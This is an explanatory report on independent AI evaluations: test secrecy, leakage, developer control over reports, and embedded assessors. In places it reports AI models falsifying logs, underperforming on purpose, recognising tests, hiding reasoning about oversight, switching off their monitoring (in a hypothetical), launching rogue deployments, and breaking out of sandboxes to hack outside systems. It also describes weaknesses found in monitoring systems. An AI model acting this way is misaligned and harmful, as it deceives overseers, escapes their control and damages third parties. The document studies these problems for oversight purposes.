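If P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅, the evaluator needs something that the developer wants to keep private. If P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅, the developer needs something that the evaluator wants to keep private. Either condition alone is a privacy problem, and the problem is mutual when both hold. (The wording that Bucknall and colleagues attach to the first condition has the two parties the wrong way round, but their definitions give the reading here.)

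| | Wants to keep private | Requires from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, internals, design, training data and methods, details of safeguards | Assurance that testers stay within agreed limits and store material securely |
| Evaluator | Questions, methods, scoring rules | The exact model version, a version without safeguards, token probabilities, internals, facts about the training data |

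The developer needs to know that the evaluator is doing what it agreed to do, and it watches the API traffic because that is the easiest way to find out. It doesn't directly need the test questions. If it could get this assurance without reading the traffic, there would be no overlap between what the evaluator needs to keep private and what the developer needs to know (P_E ∩ R_M would be empty). The same approach can shrink the other overlap, between what the developer needs to keep private and what the evaluator needs to know. An evaluator wants to know that the public will get the model it tested, and a meaningless serial number for each version would help confirm this without revealing anything about the design.

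Bucknall and colleagues use the Volkswagen emissions scandal to explain why test methods need protection as well as test questions. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in some of its cars that could detect an official emissions test. The software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, all of which matched the published test procedure. When it detected no test, it let the emission controls underperform. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that Volkswagen couldn't have written such precise software if it had known less about the test.

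An AI developer wouldn't need such an ingenious method. It usually knows when an evaluator is testing its model, and because it controls the model, it could supply a different version. The comparison fits less well when the model itself recognises a test, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.6 often seem to. This can happen without anyone intending it, and an evaluator can't prevent it by keeping its methods secret from the developer's staff.

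### ARC Prize's semi-private tasks

ARC Prize deals with the problem by assuming that some of its tasks will leak. ARC-AGI-2 has public tasks and two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. The fully private set is for a competition on the website Kaggle. Entrants submit their programs and ARC Prize runs them on the secret tasks, so it doesn't have to send the tasks out. Companies such as OpenAI and Google won't hand over their weights, so ARC Prize tests their models by sending the other set, which it calls *semi-private*, through their APIs.

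ARC Prize requires every company whose models it tests to agree to zero data retention, though it acknowledges that some leakage is still possible. It turns off web search so that a model can't leak a task through its search queries. It also tells developers not to use its tests as a development tool, which makes it harder for them to submit many versions and keep the best. About once a year, it releases a new version of ARC-AGI with new tasks.

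It watches for leaks by comparing each model's scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Any developer can train on the public tasks, which should raise scores on those tasks the most. If the gap between the two scores shrinks over the years, developers may have come to know the semi-private tasks too.

This comparison works badly once models get nearly everything right. By November 2026 the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so their scores on the public tasks could be at most 1.5 points higher, whether or not anything had leaked. The comparison also can't detect tuning that raises scores equally on both sets. Replacing tasks regularly is the more dependable of ARC Prize's defences, though a small evaluator that needs months of expert work for each scenario may not have the resources to do it.

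### What OpenAI could see of FrontierMath

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI built with OpenAI's money, is an example of a test that a developer owns. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers, so another evaluator would need OpenAI's consent to repeat the test.

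Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about any of this. Most believed their work would stay private and only Epoch would use it, according to a post that The Decoder described. Epoch's contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, but it didn't do so systematically. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a high FrontierMath score, in December. The public learned of OpenAI's support on 20 December, according to Feedbagel's *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*. Epoch didn't explain who owned the problems and who could see them until its later clarification.

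OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch called this a "verbal agreement" in the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A company could keep such a promise and still use the problems to choose between checkpoints, or to decide which branches of mathematics its training data should cover. An OpenAI employee said that the company hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, and nobody has shown that this is false. But The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, told readers he believed OpenAI's score was accurate but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. OpenAI announced its score before that set was finished.

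Besiroglu described the holdout problems as unseen by OpenAI, but Epoch clarified that OpenAI would receive them without solutions. Withholding the solutions is still useful protection, because the problems take experts hours or days to solve. However, the holdout set has only 50 problems, so a moderate advantage from having seen the solutions to the other problems could easily go unnoticed. If a model solved 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, its score on the holdout set would have to be about 12% or lower before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference.

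An evaluator that accepts a developer's money to build a test can avoid most of these problems by settling the terms before anyone writes a question. The evaluator should own the questions and withhold enough of them from the developer to reveal a leak. The developer should promise in writing not to train on the questions or use them to choose checkpoints or training data. The evaluator should also be free to name its sponsor from the first day.

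### Evaluators who help to train models

Some evaluators show their tests to a developer because the two are working together to make models safer. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published joint work on training models not to scheme. OpenAI later ran Apollo's scenarios on versions of o3 saved during training. The two organisations are now studying why models come to think about how they are graded and overseen, and what might reduce it.

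This gave OpenAI evidence that Apollo couldn't have obtained from a few days with a finished model. In a scenario that gave the model reason to falsify a log, it did so in 95.2% of samples late in one stage of training, before any safety training, and in 0.7% by the time OpenAI released it. The share of samples in which its written reasoning mentioned grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or to leave such reasoning out, and that the company is still working on telling the two apart.

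Apollo's results give no sign that OpenAI trained o3 on the tests. Such training would be expected to improve results in every scenario, but in another scenario, where the model learns that a high score will have bad consequences for it, its rate of misbehaviour (which includes deliberate underperformance) rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Once a developer has the scenarios on its own machines, however, outsiders can no longer count them as held-out tests of its future models. The same would happen if developers ran an evaluator's tests on intermediate checkpoints, as Apollo proposes, so the evaluator would need a second set of tests for the final model.

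Joint work also means that an evaluator may later have to judge training it helped to design. It may believe in the method and would be embarrassed to find that the method had failed. It may also share its partner's blind spots, since the same people will have built both the training and the tests around the ways they thought a model might scheme. The evaluator could leave the final test to colleagues who took no part in the training work, or to another organisation, and should say in its report which of its scenarios the developer has seen.

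Embedded assessments can expose tests through the devices evaluators use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) says that OpenAI will supply on-site devices and infrastructure, and that Transluce can run some of its own tools and evaluations on OpenAI's models. Anthropic has supplied equipment to METR staff. A company that issues a laptop normally administers it, and can usually see the files on it and the programs it runs. The company has good reason to keep this control, because the laptop also gives access to its own confidential information. The risk in Transluce's pilot is modest, since its main task is to review OpenAI's internal evaluations, but the announcement describes no measures to shield Transluce's own tests from OpenAI. An evaluator working on a company's machine would be wise to bring only tests that it is willing to let the company see,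 unless the contract limits what the company may monitor.

### Ways to keep a test secret

Writing fresh tests needs no new technology and no cooperation from the developer. It protects against deliberate or accidental training on old questions, but only partly against tuning to a known method. The evaluator therefore has to change the style of its scenarios as well as their details. Fresh tests also make progress harder to measure. If this year's model scores 20% on new questions and last year's scored 30% on old ones, the new questions may just be harder.

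An evaluator can reduce this problem by writing two matched sets of questions at the start. It tries both sets on models with downloadable weights, which it can run on its own computers, and adjusts them until those models do equally well on each. It then sends only set A to the developer. If the developer's next model gets 85% on set A and 65% on set B, and each set has 200 questions, the gap is far too large to be chance, and set A has probably leaked. Testing the model on set B also sends that set to the developer, so the evaluator then needs a new one.

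A trusted intermediary could see both sides' material and tell each side only what it needs to know. It could confirm to the developer that the evaluator kept to the agreed limits, and to the evaluator that it had tested the right model. Bucknall and colleagues, who present this as an idea for future work, note that it needs no technical advance, but that developers would have to give up some control over the process and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. To verify a no-retention promise, the intermediary would need to see all of the developer's logging systems, which is more than any evaluator is known to have seen.

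Secure enclaves would replace the intermediary with hardware. The developer sends an encrypted model into a sealed part of a computer, the evaluator sends encrypted questions, and only the results come out. The hardware can prove to both sides which program it is running. Andrew Trask and colleagues demonstrated a version of this in 2024. Their system could run only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and the developer had to let the evaluator see the model's architecture, though not its weights. A long agent task, in which the model uses tools and browses files for hours, would be much harder to seal off.

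*Zero-knowledge proofs* let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a certain model produced a certain result while keeping the weights secret. Bucknall and colleagues cite two such systems from 2024, but both let the developer see the whole audit, so they protect only the developer. A proof that the developer kept no copy of the questions would be more useful to evaluators, but as of early 2025 Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work towards one. Such a proof would be difficult to build, because proving that a computer carried out a calculation correctly doesn't show that nobody did anything else with the same data.

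Companies' demands for privacy may also help evaluators keep their test questions secret. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for misuse across many requests while the content stays on the customer's own servers, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI gets a label for the kind of activity involved, but its staff don't see the text. Anthropic has announced a comparable programme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Such a system would let a developer check an evaluator's requests for abuse while keeping nearly all the test questions from its staff.

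The Batch objected that hiding text from the companies' employees doesn't hide it from their systems, since their software has to read the text to scan it. When the plans became public, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Private Safety Processing is still better for an evaluator than ordinary logging, provided the developer doesn't treat a burst of questions about viruses as an attack and suspend the account.

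### The case for showing developers the test

Secrecy can make a test worse, because developers know their own models best and may notice that an evaluator has chosen a bad prompt or misconfigured a tool. After ARC Evals, the team that became METR, tested one of Anthropic's early models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the team find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about the team's approach. Bucknall and colleagues quote this remark as evidence against their own position. They reply that the developer could provide most of the same help by giving the evaluator more access to the model and more information about it. They accept that the evaluator might then waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows, because they think independence is worth it.

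Their reply is more convincing for help with setup than for help with finding errors in the test. A developer can explain how to set up its model's tools without seeing any of the questions, but it would have to see a question to point out that the listed answer is wrong.

In May 2026 Epoch used AI to review FrontierMath and flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. By June it had found errors in 42%. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public. If all the problems had been public, mathematicians would probably have found many of the errors sooner. But secrecy wasn't the only reason the errors lasted until 2026, since OpenAI had seen most of the problems and solutions.

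Errors in a secret safety test could do more harm than errors in a mathematics test. If a flawed scenario makes any sensible model look deceptive, the developer may not be able to defend itself, nor the public to judge who is right. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could check evaluators' quality, and that evaluators could be more open about tests in less sensitive areas.

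Evaluators can also share their method while keeping the test questions secret. A developer that receives ten practice scenarios and the scoring rules before the test can point out most technical mistakes, though it also learns enough to tune its models to the method later. Reviewers from another evaluator, bound to secrecy, can check the scored scenarios. Once evaluators retire a set of scenarios, they can publish all of it with the models' answers so that anyone, including the developer, can look for mistakes.

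## Reporting findings the developer may not like

The developer usually reads an evaluator's draft report before anything is published. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator gives a model 200 tasks in which it could switch off the software that monitors it, and the model does so in 12 of them (6%). Nine of those 12 cases come from the 50 tasks set in a close copy of the developer's internal systems. The rate is therefore 18% in that setting and 2% everywhere else. The evaluator writes in its draft that the model probably isn't safe to use inside the company.

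### From the draft to the public

Developers can improve a draft by checking it, because their staff know the model and can spot a misconfigured tool or a wrong figure. In its 2026 pilot with four developers, METR sent them a draft a week before publication as notice rather than for approval, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Anthropic had more power over the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

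However, a developer's comments on a draft tend to make the report milder. Suppose the developer in the invented case points out that the copy of its systems lacked one safeguard, and the evaluator changes "probably isn't safe" to "may not be safe". That correction is fair, but the developer has no reason to point out mistakes that made the model look better than it is. Its comments could therefore all be fair and still leave the report milder than a neutral reviewer's comments would.

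The developer then asks the evaluator to redact the description of its internal systems, which could help an attacker. Readers now see a 6% failure rate but can't tell that the failures cluster in the setting that matters most to the company.

Real redactions are often less harmful than that. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from its GPT-5 report: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI. He wrote that these removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. In the 2026 pilot, METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were redacted without notice to readers.

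An outsider who has read the full text can check whether redactions are reasonable. METR (2025) saw the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model's actions contribute to a later catastrophe. METR judged the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic also supplied the unredacted text for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

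Such a check doesn't cover evidence that a company never put in its report. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave out non-public evidence. Unlike a redaction, an omission isn't visible to readers of the report.

The developer can narrow a finding further in its system card. OpenAI wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it reports outside evaluators' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what is relevant. In the invented case, its card might say that outside testers saw the model interfere with monitoring in 6% of adversarial tests, broadly in line with the company's own results. That summary could be accurate without telling readers that the evaluator was worried.

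A separate report can restore the detail, but it may come late. METR's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is dated 4 April 2025 in METR's list of evaluations, more than a month after Anthropic released the model, so the report couldn't help customers who had to decide in February whether to use the model. Delay often has innocent causes, such as the time it takes to write, and it can serve the public by giving a company time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes its November 2026 pilots, includes a protocol on these "responsible disclosure periods", a term from computer security.

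Some findings may never be published. Companies could leave METR's pilot silently, and METR keeps its work on unreleased models confidential, including which developer is involved. Outsiders therefore can't count the evaluations that ended without a report.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included a public claim that was firmer than the evidence behind it. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

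METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators pointed to research going 1.97 times as fast. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's sentence accurately stated its best guess, but few readers would have taken it to mean 1.97, or to allow that the real figure might be higher.

METR's access allowed it to make public some of the uncertainty that had been lost. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, at least sixteen weeks after any such crossing.

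### What three agreements allow evaluators to publish

Under OpenAI's older terms for testing through its API, its communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Three agreements that became public in October and November 2026 give evaluators more freedom. They cover METR's work at Anthropic and the pilots that Apollo Research and Transluce are running at OpenAI.

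| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the report | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations | Transluce has editorial control |
| What the developer may have removed | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
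| What the evaluator may say about removals | That they happened, and whether its findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Further restriction | None comparable | No publication of what employees said without a formal attestation or independent proof | No results on internal-only models |
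| What a reader could learn | METR's overall verdict and roughly how much evidence is missing | Apollo's verdict, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something | Findings on released models, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |
| What a reader could not learn | The redacted evidence | An employee's account that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't prove | How OpenAI's unreleased models behaved |

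The main news when Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR was that Anthropic would have no veto, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, put this in the headline. But a developer that can't block a verdict may still be able to keep most of the evidence for it out of the published report. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research with most of its best evidence redacted, though it could still state its highest-level conclusions freely. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret.

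METR described Anthropic's right as covering "any non-public information", which sounds much broader than narrow categories agreed in advance. Either the categories are very broad, or the assessment ran under different terms. Readers can better judge how much protection an agreement gives by looking at what the developer removed as well as at the announcement.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. This concern is serious, because a detailed account from METR of how AI accelerates AI research might worsen the risk METR was assessing. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence would be dangerous to publish and how much is just commercially sensitive.

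Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the evidence matters so much in this field because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. In her view, researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Investors accept an accountant's opinion without reading the invoices because the profession largely agrees on how to read them. But two competent evaluators could look at the same evidence about loss of control and disagree, and other researchers need to see it to work out which of them is right.

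Mowshowitz quotes a rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI that covers conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish information from them unless OpenAI provides a formal attestation (an official confirmation) or Apollo establishes the point independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks in October. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's logs, it can report it. If it has no such logs, it must ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

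Requiring a company to confirm what its engineers tell evaluators is reasonable, since engineers can misremember or repeat gossip, and the company could reasonably object to seeing either published. But the rule is least useful for the facts a company most wants to keep quiet, because it has the most reason not to confirm them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain publicly such limits on reporting "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. This right lets evaluators tell readers that evidence is missing, though perhaps not what that evidence is.

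Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results on any such model. This could make an honest report misleading. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on two released models but missed frequent deception by the internal one, the public would see only the good results. Transluce has disclosed the restriction, but it wouldn't be able to say whether the missing results were good or bad.

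OpenAI has provided a partial remedy. The complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with some authority over the company will know what Transluce found. Transluce can also take disputes over redactions to the committee, either directly or after going to executives. Transluce's published terms refer to OpenAI "requesting" redactions but don't specify who decides if the two sides still disagree. Outsiders will largely be unable to see whether the committee acts on the findings.

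### Does dependence make reports less candid?

Evaluators have published several critical reports, some of them blunt, which suggests that they are not too afraid of developers to criticise them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In that part, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, relying partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. If METR had relied only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

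Other examples come from work inside companies. In the pilot with four developers, METR judged that the developers' internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small *rogue deployments*, groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make these deployments highly robust. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published that result in March 2026, and a similar one about OpenAI's monitoring in October.

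The critical May review doesn't seem to have ended METR's relationship with Anthropic, which gave it much deeper access five months later. This is only one case, and Anthropic had promised publicly to bring in outside evaluators by then, so turning away its most prominent critic would have been awkward. Still, one harsh report seems less likely to end METR's access than people fear. A less well-known evaluator might be at greater risk.

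There is also evidence on the other side. METR has admitted leaving some weak but unflattering claims out of its pilot report, partly to preserve its working relationships. Anthropic kept the most informative evidence about its own acceleration private. METR's notes on Claude Mythos 5.2 were published nearly seven weeks after the date they describe. Anthropic summarised outside tests of Claude Opus 5.5's ability to do AI research in one sentence in its executive summary. The last three cases concern what developers removed or summarised, or when something was published, and don't show that an evaluator held back its opinion.

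The published criticisms are weaker evidence of candour than they first appear. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in both of the reviews that criticised its treatment of automated research. In May it cited later evidence, including its own tests, that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question, and in November it again judged the risk to be low. A developer can easily accept criticism of its reasoning from an evaluator that agrees with its conclusion. No evaluator told a company in these reports to withdraw a model or stop using it, which is the finding that would hurt a developer most. The models may not have warranted it, but nobody has yet seen how these evaluators, and the developers reviewing their drafts, would handle such a finding.

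Published reports can't show whether unfavorable findings are being withheld. Suppose evaluators complete twenty assessments in a year, and eight find something serious. If all twenty are published, readers see eight critical reports out of twenty. If the four worst are withheld, readers see four out of sixteen. Both records contain plenty of criticism, so a reader who didn't know there had been twenty assessments couldn't tell that any were missing.

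Comparing reports made with and without a developer's cooperation doesn't help much either. METR has evaluated DeepSeek's models with no company involvement, but those models differ from OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and so did the access and information METR had. Any difference in how harshly METR writes about them might therefore reflect a real difference in risk or in evidence.

Comparing versions of a single report is more useful. METR published its original review of Anthropic's automated research section and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, each with an appendix on the differences. It recommended that readers use the original. Outsiders can see how Anthropic's response affected METR's text, but not any changes METR made before it finished the first version.

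Announcing assessments in advance also makes a missing report easier to notice. Apollo has promised two reports on its work at OpenAI, and Transluce has described what it plans to assess and publish. If any of these reports failed to appear, journalists could ask why. They would not have known to ask if a company had quietly left METR's pilot.

### The Audit Cards survey

Readers can judge a report more fairly if it states the conditions under which the evaluation was done. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined how often reports do this. They took 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside organisations, and scored each on nine points, with 2 for comprehensive reporting, 1 for minimal reporting and 0 for none.

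| What the report should cover | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 |
| Review of the work, and contact details for corrections | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity: how the evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

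The reports did worst on the two points that matter most for judging independence. Only three of the 20 included anything about how the developer chose the evaluators or who paid them, and none covered this fully. Seven gave some information about access and resources, such as whether the evaluators could switch off safeguards and how much time they had, but none covered this fully. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, but only three their background.

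Outside evaluators did not score much better than developers. The sample included seven reports by Apollo Research, METR and the British institute, all of which scored zero on integrity. Their overall average was about 1.0, compared with about 0.8 for the developers' own documents. Scores for Google DeepMind's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, which suggests that the company had no fixed practice.

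Staufer and colleagues scored only how thoroughly the reports covered each point. An evaluator that said nobody had reviewed its work, and explained why, would get full marks for review. A low score for integrity therefore means only that a reader couldn't tell from the report whether the evaluator had a conflict of interest. With 20 reports and a three-point scale, small differences between organisations mean little.

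Staufer and colleagues propose *audit cards*, a standard set of disclosures covering the same nine points, which evaluators could publish separately or include in a system card. The newest report in their sample dates from February 2025, and practice has since improved in places. METR now opens many of its reports with a note on independence or redactions, and Transluce has promised to document its conditions at OpenAI using the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. An audit card can show readers who was in a position to make the evaluator leave out a finding, though it can't reveal the finding itself.

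### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company learn a lot from its staff, who can tell them which logs to ask for and which official accounts to doubt. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff in a dispute that may make such conversations harder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October and linked them to an allegation that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

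Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident involving Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. On 8 October they published a four-page letter, which TechCrunch covered the same day. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they denied any foul play in their communication with METR. They also denied leaking concerns to The Information, a technology news site, about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model.

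OpenAI says the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR. The day after the letter, OpenAI accused the three of a "significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) also reports that denial.

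The researchers give different accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never completed her request to remove it. If both accounts are right, the official reason for at least one of the dismissals was unrelated to an outside evaluator.

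Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders can't determine who is telling the truth. A company that shows evaluators its secrets has to be able to act against staff who pass on information they shouldn't, or it will stop letting evaluators in. But if Korbak lost his job for doing what the job required, OpenAI punished the kind of openness that makes an independent investigation possible.

The dismissals could discourage employees from talking to evaluators whichever account is true. The three wrote that the abrupt dismissals and the way OpenAI communicated them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to tell an evaluator as little as possible. The evaluator would then get accurate answers to its questions but no hints about what else to ask, and its report wouldn't show that anything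 was missing. But the only evidence for this effect is the word of three people who had just lost their jobs and were defending their reputations.

They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI continued to work with METR, which it included in its November pilots. It is harder to judge whether the dismissals led to reduced access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilots as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, but nothing public connects the restrictions to the dismissals.

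Apollo's attestation rule could make employees more cautious. The rule offers them some protection, because their remarks can't go straight into a published report. But when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm something an engineer said, OpenAI learns that somebody disclosed it, and may be able to guess who if few people knew. Apollo could reduce this risk by looking for documents first and asking for an attestation only when it finds none. OpenAI could reduce it further by giving staff a written list of what they may tell evaluators.

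## Evaluators working inside the company

An evaluator that tests a model through an API can see how the model responds to the evaluator's prompts, but not what the model does for the developer's staff, how engineers trained it or whether anyone monitors it while it works. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company and can investigate all of this.

They can also check what the company tells them. If a questionnaire asks whether a developer monitors all its AI agents, the answer can be wrong because the person filling it in doesn't know about every agent. An evaluator on site can ask for a list of the agents that ran on a given day, compare it with the monitoring logs and find out why any are missing.

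### The breach at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked into computers at Hugging Face. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the known breakouts all belonged to one cluster of activity in May and June. He said they involved the same few experimental models and the same flawed testing procedures, which OpenAI had since dropped.

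Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in making this argument. But its point about timing is hard to dispute, since an evaluator that receives a model shortly before release can't prevent harm the model did months earlier.

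Apollo also argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. If Chen's account is right, the breach is a good example. The same models might have harmed nobody under better procedures, and even a perfect test of the models would not have revealed the bad procedures.

Chen said that OpenAI now monitors all its training runs, not just its deployed models, which implies that some runs had gone unmonitored. An embedded evaluator would have had a fair chance of finding that gap by asking which runs the monitors covered, but it might have spent its time on something else. OpenAI's own staff had more access than any evaluator is likely to get, and they had not closed the gap. Embedding only adds a few people who may notice a problem and have no project of their own to protect.

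Outsiders also had reason to want an evaluator inside the company who could report to them. The Australian government said OpenAI told it about a breach of the national health-care system 84 days after the breach happened. On the day of Chen's interview, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had again reached the internet without permission, for the first time since it took preventive measures. It had paused training of its latest models and was reviewing logs of its agents' activity back to January. Unless an evaluator can read those logs, the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of them.

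### From one evaluator to four organisations

Embedding evaluators in companies grew out of reviews in which they saw non-public information. For its review of a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In its pilot with four developers, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR also had access to internal models and their raw chains of thought.

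80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic on a red-teaming exercise.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI, spending six days on site. They could study records of what the model involved had done, but they could not query it, so they couldn't run experiments to find out why it had acted that way. With access to the model, an investigator can recreate the situation and change one thing at a time, for example by adding a clear instruction not to attack outside computers. If the model then stops, it may have misunderstood the limits of its task, an explanation that becomes much less likely if it carries on. During the same period, METR published a post on the questions that outside investigations of such incidents should answer and the access they might need.

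The chief executives promised much more in September. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, using the phrase "employee-like access".

Ten days later OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one priority was to check the company's *safety cases*. A safety case is a structured argument that a company manages the risks of some activity adequately. It consists of specific, testable claims and must state its assumptions and the remaining risk. OpenAI wanted assessors to judge whether the evidence held up, whether staff had followed the conditions of each safety case, and whether training rewarded deception. It expected several assessors to take different parts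 according to their expertise, which already sounded more like a set of separate jobs than an employee's access.

Anthropic was the first to host a team of outside evaluators. In October it gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal AI tools. Anthropic has promised to give an embedded team continuous access, while the OpenAI pilots whose lengths have been announced last weeks or months. In these respects, METR's staff at Anthropic seem closer to employees than the evaluators in OpenAI's pilots do. Accenture, which Anthropic pays, is also set to do embedded work at Anthropic.

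On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo's is the most ambitious. According to Apollo Research, six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment and control mechanisms or those of their successors. OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, turns this into four claims for Apollo to test:

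1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. No model has tried to subvert control while OpenAI's staff were using it internally.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind any such attempt.

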